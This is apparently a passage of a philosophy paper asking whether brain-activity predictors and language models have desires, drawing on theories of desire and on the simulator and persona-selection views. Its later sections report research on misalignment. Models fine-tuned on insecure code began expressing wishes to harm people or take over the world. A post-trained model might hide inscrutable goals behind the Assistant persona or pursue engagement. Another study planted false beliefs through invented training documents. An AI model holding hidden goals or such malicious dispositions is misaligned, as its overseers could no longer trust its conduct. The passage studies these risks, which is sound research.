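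Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, accepts that desire is linked to pleasure but offers a counterexample to this version of the link. Charlotte would like to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She loses interest once she believes either that she will or that she won't. So she has a desire without the disposition to feel pleased when she believes it is satisfied. Smithies proposes that wanting something is a disposition to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. This fits Charlotte's case, but one objection is that animals with little imagination would then have few desires. Another objection, which applies to both versions, is that satisfying a desire seems to cause pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect.

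Evidence from neuroscience also separates pleasure from wanting. Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a taste or other reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after it. The two normally occur together, but Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats without their dopamine-releasing reward systems still enjoy tastes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). These rats no longer seek food, and they starve unless someone feeds them. Berridge's "wanting" is a particular brain process, narrower than ordinary wanting, which can include a considered wish to learn French.

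Given this distinction, a brain predictor's accuracy about pursuit is poor evidence that it feels pleasure. A network trained on recordings of dopamine neurons could learn to predict when a mouse will go for the spout and still contain nothing that corresponds to the taste of the water. If the recordings also covered the circuits for pleasure, the network would output numbers describing their activity, but those numbers would amount to pleasure only if simulating a feeling could produce one, which is a separate question.

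A pleasure theorist should therefore say that the predictor wants water only if it feels something, and its training gives no reason to think it does. How the network is set up matters little on this account. Strawson's example of immobile creatures shows that a system can't be ruled out just because it only outputs numbers. Frozen weights don't rule it out either, because the network's internal activity still changes from moment to moment. Adding a mechanical tongue would make the network look more like a mouse, but it wouldn't give the network any pleasure.

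### Wanting as treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, feelings and shifts of attention that people associate with desire. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Arpaly and Schroeder develop this into an account of intrinsic desires. To want something for its own sake, on their account, is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In one example, a beginning dancer, Juan, steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If the smile makes his brain release a learning signal that strengthens his tendency to take that step, then he wanted the smile or what it stood for, such as her approval.

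According to Pober, the reward system constantly computes how much reward the animal is receiving, $r$, and how much it can expect to receive next, $\hat r$. In a simple version, the learning signal is the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward expected for that moment, and it corrects the next expectation:

$$\delta = r - \hat r, \qquad \hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r + \alpha\,\delta$$

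The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction. Suppose a drop of water after an unfamiliar tone is worth 8 to a thirsty mouse, and $\alpha$ is one half. The mouse expects nothing on the first trial, so $\delta$ is 8 and the expectation rises to 4. On the second trial $\delta$ is 4, and on the third it is 2, which brings the expectation to 7. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the mouse wants water because water drives these corrections.

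The account handles the case of Radioman well, since he is disposed to turn on radios but, in Quinn's description, does not find them rewarding. But it also implies that neither a push to act nor pleasure is essential to desire, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* describes as the book's central claim about desire. A creature could then want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to act, provided that its representations of sunshine drove the right sort of learning. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that they are describing what desire turned out to be, and that scientific discoveries often look odd beforehand.

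A network in training does learn, but from its prediction errors rather than from water. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because that kind of learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of their outputs. He argues that systems trained by supervised learning, which is how brain predictors learn, are not agents. Even if accuracy counted as the network's reward, this would at most give the network a desire for accuracy.

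Freezing the network's weights doesn't by itself rule out wanting on this account, because a network can still learn through changes in its internal activity. To predict the dopamine neurons of the mouse with the unfamiliar tone, a network has to output something like 8, 4, 2 over successive drops. If its weights are fixed, it must track the mouse's expectation in its own internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models with frozen weights still learn from examples in their prompts, and they cite evidence that this resembles statistical inference.

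So an accurate predictor could contain a working copy of the mouse's reward learning. While the network receives recorded activity, the copy only follows what happened to the mouse. If the network instead controlled a tongue and received a signal for each real drop, the drops would update the copied expectation, which would then affect when the tongue licked. Arpaly and Schroeder would find it hard to explain why this was not reward learning, unless they required a biological reward system.

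### Wanting as expecting a reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers adoring a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. Because Marge's reward system responded to the frog legs and Homer's did not respond to the chocolate, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that she wanted frog legs all along and he did not want the chocolate. They can reply that Marge wanted a certain taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them.

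On his revised theory, to want something is to expect, through one's own reward system, that it will be rewarding. His main argument is that desires cause people and animals to go after things, so they have to be active before the things arrive, whereas a response to a reward comes afterwards. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light came on. In early trials, their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Later, these neurons responded to the light instead, because it now predicted the juice. The response to the light comes early enough to move the monkey's hand.

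Addiction is the hard case for Pober. Drugs flood the reward system with dopamine, and the system then keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the user gets. Arpaly and Schroeder regard the resulting extra pull as a fault added to the user's desire, and conclude that addicts deserve less blame than their behaviour suggests. For Pober, the inflated expectation is the desire, so an addict who gets little from the drug may still want it intensely. This fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. But Berridge does not think these circuits compute expected or received reward, and Pober acknowledges that he is translating the findings into a framework Berridge rejects.

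Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because of direction of fit. They argue that a prediction is true or false, and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a desire can have the same content as a prediction but differ in how the person should use it. Suppose someone both believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wants it to be, then wakes up to grey skies. They should give up the belief, but if they had a machine that controlled the weather, they should use it to satisfy the desire.

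### Why predicting the mouse's reward is not enough

Pober's definition of wanting requires an expectation in the organism's own reward system, so a network does not qualify just by predicting everything a thirsty brain does. A neuroscientist who watches a monkey's dopamine neurons on a screen may know exactly when they will fire without coming to want apple juice. Even an expectation about one's own rewards is not enough if it is merely a belief. Before the dinner, Marge's expectation of frog legs was only a belief, whereas Homer's watering mouth was a sign that his reward system had made its own prediction.

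The mouse's learning signal and the network's prediction error can differ on the same trial. By the fourth trial, the mouse with the unfamiliar tone expects a reward of 7, but the spout is blocked, so $r$ is 0 and the learning signal is −7. Suppose the brain predictor receives a record of the missing drop and correctly forecasts the −7. Its own error is zero, so training does not change its weights. If a drop worth 7 arrives instead, the mouse gets what it expected and its learning signal is 0. A network that had forecast a signal of 3 would be wrong, and training would change its weights even though the water came.

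In a reward system, the rewards an animal receives correct its expectation of reward, and that expectation helps move the animal. An ordinary predictor's forecast is corrected by recorded brain activity instead, and it doesn't move anything. Even a faithful copy of the mouse's expectation inside the network is still an expectation of the mouse's reward as long as only the mouse's water can confirm it. Wiring the copy to a tongue and to reports of real drops could supply both missing connections, and then Pober, like Arpaly and Schroeder, would have some reason to say that the system wanted water. Adding a tongue would not be enough if the copied expectation played no part in moving it, or if reports of the water never reached the part of the network that represents reward, because the system would still lack an expected reward of its own.

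Frozen weights are a problem for this account too. Pober identifies a lasting desire with a readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues such as the light, and a signal that nothing could learn from would hardly count as a learning signal. A system with frozen weights would therefore have to learn in its internal activity.

### Wanting as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett attribute desires to a system based on its behaviour, not on a particular state inside it. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation, in their sense, yields accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work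 out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no use, since we can tell when it has this desire only from its falling. But if a woman buys a coffee because she wants one, we can predict that she will lose interest after several cups and may want another tomorrow.

In favour of the view, people correctly attributed desires to one another for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons, and aliens with completely different insides could presumably have desires too. The usual objection is that the view attributes desires too freely, for example to thermostats. Dennett accepts that it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting something, but he adds that we should attribute no more than we need to predict its behaviour, as Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*. A thermostat cannot tell rooms from boilers, so it has no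 beliefs about either. Lederman and Mahowald similarly exclude ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even though a user might be convinced that it has desires. The explanation that ELIZA looks up stock replies is better because it also predicts the program's mistakes.

When the predictor only outputs numbers, a strong alternative to the hypothesis that it wants water is that it forecasts the activity of whichever mouse was recorded. Both hypotheses are easy to use and lead to similar predictions for a thirsty mouse, but the second also works for sated, sleeping and frightened mice. Anyone who predicts the network's outputs by assuming a desire for water is attributing that desire to the recorded mouse. In Dennett's terms, we can take the design stance towards the network, treating it as a device built for forecasting, and reserve the intentional stance, which explains behaviour through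 beliefs and desires, for the mouse.

If the network had a body, wanting water might explain its behaviour well, but only if that behaviour depended on whether water arrived. The toy network that learned only from a working spout would fail, because it would lick a dry one just as often. The repaired network, which had also learned from a dry spout, would lick more the longer it went without water and stop after drinking, which is much closer to how something that wanted water would behave. Frozen weights matter little within a session, but they might prevent the system from adapting to a new kind of spout, so the explanation would work in fewer circumstances. Some researchers have turned this comparison of explanations into formal measures of agency.

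According to functionalism, a close relative of interpretationism, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles. A functionalist would look beyond the tongue's behaviour for a variable inside the network that plays the causal role of thirst. The repaired network has such a variable, which would begin to respond to real water if the network were given a real spout.

### What the debate about language models adds

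Philosophers have argued about the desires of language models in more detail than about those of brain predictors, and both kinds of system learn by prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two reasons to doubt that language models have desires on the interpretationist view. The first is that a model that only produces text might seem to have too few actions available for its behaviour to reveal desires. They answer that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only through text could still want things. They also point to games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 made higher offers after it had played the responder.

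Coding agents, language models with tools for writing and testing software, provide stronger evidence of wanting. They break a large task into parts and try again when a plan fails. But their users set the goals, each session usually starts afresh, and the behaviour may come from many separate tendencies rather than one coherent set of desires.

The other worry is instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. A small change to the prompt can completely change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent in a chess session wants to win but the agent in a poetry session does not. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the behaviour in every session. They leave the question open and suggest that studying the models' internal states may do more to settle it than studying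 behaviour alone.

Their first reply applies quite naturally to a brain predictor. Perhaps the network as a whole has no thirst, but a rollout that starts from a thirsty mouse does. The reply about actions applies much less well, because text can inform people, win games and run programs, whereas predicted firing rates usually go into a file. Using the predictions to move a tongue would help, though perhaps less than it seems. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires, including a character in a simulated town whose description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to PhilPeople's summary, Butlin replies in *The agency in language agents* that such systems may not be agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. A system that moves a tongue as a mouse's brain probably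 would have moved it has a similar structure.

Frankish is more sceptical that language models have desires than that they have beliefs. He asked ChatGPT a series of questions about where the novelist Balzac married, and found that he could predict the answers only by crediting it with the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv. Dennett's method for desires is to attribute those a system ought to have, given its needs. For example, we predict that a dehydrated animal will head for water because it needs water. Frankish argues that a language model is a static system with no needs, so nothing justifies saying that it wants to inform or comfort anyone. He allows it one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, whose aim is to produce cooperative replies. He therefore calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost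 no desires.

The thirsty-mouse predictor seems to lack desires in the same way. It may contain a lot of information about thirst, but it does not need water, and at most it makes forecasts. Adding a mechanical tongue would not change this, because the machine would run just as well without water. *Desire homuncularism* extends the doubt to AI systems with bodies, which may still lack the kind of caring that builds up from many small parts of an organism.

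Frankish's argument depends heavily on need. But when Allen and colleagues switched on thirst neurons in sated mice, the mice worked for water they didn't need, and it would be strange to deny that they wanted it. Frankish could answer that those neurons exist because mice in general need water, and that nothing comparable is true of the network. But that answer counts the network's history against it, and an interpretationist is supposed to judge by behaviour.

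The table applies to a network accurate enough to track the mouse's thirst. In the last column, the network also controls a body at a real spout and receives reports of the water it gets.

| Account of wanting | Outputs only numbers | Weights frozen | Controls a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | No | No difference | Yes, if it uses whatever means bring water; doubtful if it can only lick |
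| Disposition to feel pleasure | Only if it feels something | No difference | No difference |
| Treating water as a reward (Arpaly and Schroeder) | No, it follows the mouse's learning | Any reward learning must happen in its internal activity | Arguably yes, if real drops drive that learning |
| Expecting water to be rewarding (Pober) | No, it predicts the mouse's reward | Any reward learning must happen in its internal activity | Arguably yes, if real drops correct the expectation and the expectation guides action |
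| Best explanation of behaviour (Dennett; Lederman and Mahowald) | No, forecasting explains its outputs better | Little difference within a session | Yes, if its behaviour depends on water in many circumstances |

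## The simulator view of language models, applied to brain predictors

The idea that a rollout might be thirsty while the network behind it is not closely resembles an argument about language models. In 2022 a writer using the pseudonym janus argued that people who looked for a language model's goals often looked in the wrong place. A model such as GPT-3 learns a rule for continuing text. If the text begins with a smuggler who has to cross a border, the model continues with a smuggler who plans a route and bribes the guards. If it begins with the guards, the same model can continue with people trying to catch smugglers. Janus called the model a simulator and whatever it depicts at a given moment a simulacrum (plural simulacra). A simulacrum can be a person with a plan, several people at once, or something without goals, such as a storm.

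Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge, and another student could pass under the same laws. With a language model, the prompt sets up a character, the model adds a word, and that word becomes part of the prompt for the next. In janus's view, a goal that shows up in the text belongs to the character and not to the rule that generates the character's words.

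Janus argued against treating the model as an agent whose one goal is to predict text well. Such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve its own abilities and resist shutdown. Janus saw no sign of this in GPT-3 and thought its training gave no reason to expect any. The training text already exists and the model's predictions cannot change it, so training cannot strengthen a tendency to bring about text that is easier to predict. The same is true of the recordings that a brain predictor learns from, which its predictions cannot change either.

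This led janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis, which says that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The name comes from an older thesis that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with any goal. You therefore can't tell what a model's characters want from how well it predicts. A better model of chess games predicts a beginner's blunders more accurately, and a better model of mice predicts both the thirsty mouse's licking and the sated mouse's indifference. The thesis covers only what a predictor can simulate. The further claim that the predictor has no goal of its own rests on the argument about training.

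### Role-play and undecided characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. It suggests describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can talk about what the character believes and wants without attributing beliefs and desires to the model. An actor usually studies one part in advance, but a language model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

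Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may just give answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever settling on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. They call this a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over the characters that fit the text so far.

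A brain predictor could leave thirst undecided in the same way. Take the neuron that fires five times after the tone, on average, in a thirsty mouse and once in a sated one, and suppose the training data contained equally many trials of each kind. If the network receives one trial with $k$ spikes and no other information, the odds that the mouse is thirsty are

$$\frac{P(\text{thirsty} \mid k)}{P(\text{sated} \mid k)} = \frac{e^{-5}\,5^k}{e^{-1}\,1^k} = e^{-4}\,5^k$$

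Three spikes give odds of about 2.3 to 1 that the mouse is thirsty, a probability of 70 per cent. Five spikes would give 98 per cent. If an ideal network drew its next inputs at random from its own predictions, about seven in ten rollouts starting from three spikes would depict a thirsty mouse and the rest a sated one. A network that outputs only an average, as POCO does, would predict 3.8 spikes on the next trial, which is typical of neither mouse. So a brain predictor produces distinct simulacra from an ambiguous start only if someone samples from its predictions.

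Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own. But they concede that once role-play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". A person who has sent money to a fraudster's bank account gains little from learning that the chatbot was only playing a fraudster. A network that controls a mechanical tongue will empty the water bottle whether or not the network itself is thirsty. The concession concerns only the effects of role-play and leaves open whether the simulator has acquired a goal. They also restrict their account to base models, which have learned only to predict text. After fine-tuning, they write, the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

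### Three steps from text to thirst

Applied to a brain predictor, the argument runs:

1. The training loss rewards only accurate prediction.
2. One set of weights continues both thirsty and sated activity, depending on the input.
3. So no single drive belongs to the weights.

The first premise is true of the forecasting systems described earlier, although CalM complicates janus's reason for thinking it matters. Xu and colleagues sometimes feed CalM its own predictions during training, so a prediction can affect the network's next input. But the target is still the recorded activity. If the network steered the simulated mouse towards activity that was easy to predict, its loss would rise unless the real mouse's activity had gone the same way.

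A loss that rewards only prediction can still produce a model with other tendencies. A model can predict real text very well and still generate text that looks nothing like it. Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, imagines adding a token (a word or piece of a word) to a good language model's vocabulary that never occurs in real text. The altered model gives the new token a probability of 1 per cent at every step, which raises its loss by only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the new token with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, about 99.996 per cent. After that token, the model can generate anything, because its predictions there never affect its loss on real text.

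Brain predictors could have the same gap. Suppose a network's rollouts were slightly smoother than real recordings, and input that smooth consistently biased its predictions towards thirst. One-step tests on real recordings would never reveal this. Nothing in the training makes this flaw likely, and training a network partly on its own output, as with CalM, should help to expose it. But the first premise, about what training selects for, applies only to the inputs that training covers.

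Barnes points out in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* that training encourages a language model to compute things early in a text that will help it predict later words. A brain predictor might similarly keep track of thirst even when thirst hardly affects the next few spikes, because it will matter once the tone sounds. Doing so improves the network's predictions without giving it any reason to bring about what it predicts.

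Whether the second premise holds depends on the recordings. If a laboratory trains a network only on recordings from thirsty mice and discards the end of each session, when the mice have lost interest, the network may continue almost any activity as if it came from a thirsty mouse. That tendency would be a constant property of the weights, but it would be a poor copy of thirst, because a mouse stops being thirsty after drinking enough water.

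Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs care, because a similar argument applies to the mouse. Its brain has almost the same wiring at the start of a session, when the mouse is thirsty, as an hour later, when it is not. In one sense, then, no single drive belongs to the wiring. But the mouse's wiring also underlies a lasting disposition to become thirsty when it is short of water and to drink until the thirst is gone. The weights of a good brain predictor could contain a similar rule, like the one the toy network learned from dry spouts. The state of the mouse's own blood triggers the rule in the mouse, while whichever recording someone loads triggers it in the network.

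The argument therefore rules out a drive that is always active, which mice don't have either. To show that the weights favour no particular goal, one would need a network that can simulate agents with conflicting goals. Language models do this easily, since the same weights can simulate both the smuggler and the guards. A thirsty mouse and a sated one may well be the same animal an hour apart, and their goals don't conflict in this way.

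### One person or the whole internet

Suppose a laboratory trains a network on recordings of one ambitious person. Hunger, tiredness and mood vary between recordings, so the network has to infer them from its input, but ambition may hardly vary. Say this person accepts extra work 90 per cent of the time, whatever else is going on, and researchers can read each choice from the predicted brain activity. The network can do well by always predicting a 90 per cent chance that the person accepts.

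A second network learns from this person and from another who accepts extra work 30 per cent of the time, with equal amounts of data from each. It has to infer whose brain activity it is predicting. If someone has refused twice, the odds that this is the ambitious person are $0.1^2$ to $0.7^2$, or 1 to 49. The network then predicts that the person will accept next time with a probability of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3, or about 31 per cent.

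| Choices in the input so far | Trained on one person | Trained on two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| Accepted twice | 90% | 84% |
| Refused twice | 90% | 31% |

The two-person network is a fairly good example of a conditional simulator, but the one-person network is not when it comes to lasting motives. Its simulated subject can be hungry or full, tired or rested, but is always ambitious. A reader of Barnes's post similarly argued that language models should behave differently in different contexts because they learn from text by many agents, whereas behaviour cloning traditionally copies a single agent. That reason to expect varied behaviour largely disappears when a network is trained on one subject.

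Barnes also suggests that it may be fairly easy to distil an agent that a model simulates into the model itself, and that this might happen by accident. This is speculative, but a network trained on one person's brain activity would start closer to that outcome than a model of the internet, because it has only one agent to simulate. The network still wouldn't necessarily be ambitious, just as a novelist who could write only one character need not share that character's aims. But the variety of a language model's simulacra is evidence against a goal in its weights, and that evidence is missing for a network with a single subject.

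Existing and planned systems fall between these extremes. If two of the mice that Wang and colleagues recorded differed in some lasting motive and the recordings showed it, the difference would probably end up in the small parts of the network fitted to each animal. Changing the simulacrum's motives would then mean swapping those weights instead of changing the prompt. The same could happen with the roughly 100 people in Stanford's project. Anyone willing to spend about 140 hours being scanned has more patience than most, so even data from all of them would cover only a narrow range of some motives. But a person's ambitions can change over five years, which would give even a one-person network some variation to learn from.

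### Brain states as prompts

Text is a product of behaviour, and very different processes can produce the same sentence. Greenblatt gave a language model the start of a news story about the American politician John McCain being seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. By his estimate, the model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. It presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, so its continuation reflected a range of possible authors. Greenblatt therefore denies that a simulacrum corresponds to any single real agent.

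Neural activity is part of the process that produces behaviour. Someone can write "I'm so thirsty" as a joke or as a character's line, but a raised firing rate in the median preoptic thirst neurons is much closer to thirst. Recordings leave out most of the brain, so a neural prompt, like a text prompt, leaves a lot uncertain. But when the animal is known, the uncertainty is about the rest of its brain and body, rather than about which of millions of possible authors wrote the text.

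This difference makes the simulated mouse's thirst easier to take seriously in one way, because a neural rollout may contain a variable that does much of what the thirst neurons do. It also makes the thirst harder to take seriously, because predicted firing rates, unlike text, have no effect on anyone until someone decodes them or connects them to a body.

Text prompts also offer more control than neural ones. Anyone can write about a sailor who has had no water for three days, but researchers can't compose a brain state from scratch. They would have to start from a recording and perhaps alter part of it, such as by raising the activity of the thirst neurons in a sated mouse. The result might resemble the mixed states that Allen and colleagues produced with light, which a network trained on ordinary recordings would be poorly prepared to continue. A character in a text can also vanish when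 the scene changes, and another can take over. A rollout of one mouse's brain activity has no other characters, though its thirst can end when the simulated mouse drinks, or when errors build up and the activity drifts.

### Training a model to be the Assistant

Chatbots have had a further kind of training that brain predictors lack. In this stage, called post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant, so that it gives responses they prefer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the result in terms close to janus's. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, when it learns to predict text. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. All three authors work at Anthropic, which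 makes the chatbot Claude.

Their main evidence is how models generalise. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training shifted the Assistant towards a malicious character. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because supplying it is then merely helpful. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states.

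Measurements of models' internal activity also support the simulator view. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) collected the patterns of internal activity that go with different characters in several models. The main direction along which these patterns vary tracks how far a model is in its usual Assistant mode. Marks and colleagues add that this direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. Post-training also creates some new internal features, so it does more than select from existing characters.

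In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if models trained on it had stayed friendly, supporters could have counted that as a success too. A co-author replied that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, which doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. The reader disputed this but agreed that the bird names were harder to explain away. As the reader also said, predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

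The paper's most useful experiment on whether weights can have goals involves a coin toss. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a message in which a user offers Claude one of two tasks, depending on the toss. Heads means working out a probability with dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, while the user is still speaking, so the next word is not the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

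On this test, the weights acquired a preference between the outcomes from post-training, not from learning to predict text. Brain predictors have been trained only to predict, so base models are the better comparison for them. A brain predictor with a similar bias would predict drops of water more often than they came in comparable recordings. But one model and ten tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, and a base model has learned from so many authors that its neutrality is little evidence about a network trained on one person.

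### Agency behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a post-trained model has goals besides the Assistant's. The model might have inscrutable goals of its own and play the Assistant only as a means to them. AI researchers picture such an alien mind as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is more like an operating system or a simulation engine, and any agency belongs to the characters it runs.

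Other possibilities are less extreme. Post-training might create a simple router that selects which character the model plays. If developers trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, it might learn to try one character after another until the user seemed interested. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had that goal. A human-like actor might also be playing the Assistant, and could distort the part for reasons of its own. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without ever intending to.

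The coin-toss result fits three explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues count the result only as evidence against treating a post-trained model as a pure predictor.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) studies the problem using false beliefs. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B, a chatbot model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 20,000 invented documents describing a mistake that Qwen3 supposedly makes, along with the correct fact. A model that predicts what the character Qwen3 would say should repeat the mistake, while one that simply is the character should use everything it has learned and answer correctly. The model repeated several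 harmless mistakes more often when told that it was Qwen3 than when told that it was Claude, but it adopted the error much less when a false answer could hurt someone. The experimenters conclude that it behaves a little like a predictor but mostly as if it were the character. They acknowledge that it may have taken the name as an instruction to play a role.

A brain predictor should clearly count as a predictor under this test. Just after the spout is blocked, the mouse still expects water, so a network whose inputs include the blockage will score best by predicting the activity of a mouse that is mistaken.

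For the same reason, the operating-system view seems to suit a brain predictor best. Its training never rewarded choosing one character over another, so a router would have been useless. But the possibility of a story has a counterpart in brain predictors. Recordings of mice working for water tend to begin with thirst and end with satiety. A network that could follow a whole session might learn this pattern and let thirst fade after an hour of simulated time, even if no simulated water had arrived. Someone watching the rollout could easily mistake this for a satisfied drive.

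### Whether the labels explain anything

Barnes doubts that calling a language model a simulator adds much to saying that it predicts which token would come next in its training data. Greenblatt would drop the word, partly because it suggests one definite simulated world. According to a comment on *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, the AI researcher Alex Turner complained that talk of "simulating stuff" can give a false sense of understanding. "Agent" has a similar weakness. If we call a network with a mechanical tongue an agent, we still don't know whether it will stop licking when the spout runs dry. To find out, we would have to look at its training data and its connections to the world.

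In reply to Greenblatt, one reader argued that talking only about prediction invites confused questions, such as whether GPT is an agent that just wants to minimise its loss. Separating the simulator from its simulacra shows that there are two things to ask about. This distinction carries over well to brain predictors. Someone who calls a network thirsty could mean its weights, which stay the same when the recording changes, or one particular rollout. But "simulator" also suggests many characters, which a network trained on one person doesn't have. For such a network, Barnes's advice to think about exactly what is in the training data is more useful than the terminology.

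### From the weights to the simulated mouse

The simulator view implies fairly firmly that a network trained only to predict the brain activity of subjects with different motives has no fixed goal, such as getting water, in its weights. Its supporters disagree about whether the simulacra have goals. Janus was willing to describe some of them as agents with goals, and Marks and colleagues find it sensible to attribute goals to characters in generated text. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a simulacrum only appears to have goals, to the extent that it plays its part convincingly.

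Philosophers are also divided. Jonathan Birch regards the characters in chatbots as illusions. He points out that a company may process successive steps of one conversation in different data centres, so only the text persists throughout. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character is a pattern in the conversation, not something inside any one model, and that by the interpretationist standard it plausibly has desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise ties chatbots' "quasi-desires" to threads of conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that characters are short-lived on the simulator view, but that some personas, including the Assistant, seem to have dedicated mechanisms inside the model.

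One of Keeling and Street's comparisons applies to neural rollouts, although their argument depends on a user and a model interpreting each other, and a rollout has no such partner. When two people play Dungeons & Dragons and one plays a ruthless queen, attributing desires to the queen helps to predict the game, but the players' minds explain it better, so we need not suppose that the queen has a mind too. In one-step prediction, the recorded mouse is like the player, because its thirst already explains why the network's output looks thirsty. That explanation weakens once a rollout runs past the end of the recording. The real mouse may have gone to sleep by then, while the simulated one is still licking. We can still say that the network is forecasting what such a mouse would do, but to predict the next lick, we would have to estimate how thirsty the simulated mouse is.

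## What imitation learning shows about copying a motivated agent

A simulated mouse that keeps licking after the recording ends imitates a real one. Engineers have studied imitation for decades, mostly with cars and robots. In imitation learning, they record a demonstrator, such as a human driver, and train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The driver wants to arrive without hitting anyone, but the recordings contain only the situations the driver faced and the actions the driver took.

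The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as prediction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives its loss, which in simplified notation is

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{demonstrations}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected total reward $r$ over $T$ steps:

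$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The second formula adds a reward and averages over situations that the policy itself brings about, so training can strengthen an action because of what it leads to. In behaviour cloning, the situations come from the demonstrator, and training strengthens an action only if the demonstrator took it.

Suppose a thirsty mouse licks after 90 per cent of tones and misses the rest through inattention. A cloned policy minimises its average loss, at 0.33, by also licking after 90 per cent of tones. If it licked after 99 per cent, it would collect more water, but its loss would rise to 0.47. Reinforcement learning with water as the reward would push it towards 100 per cent.

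### Brain recordings as richer labels

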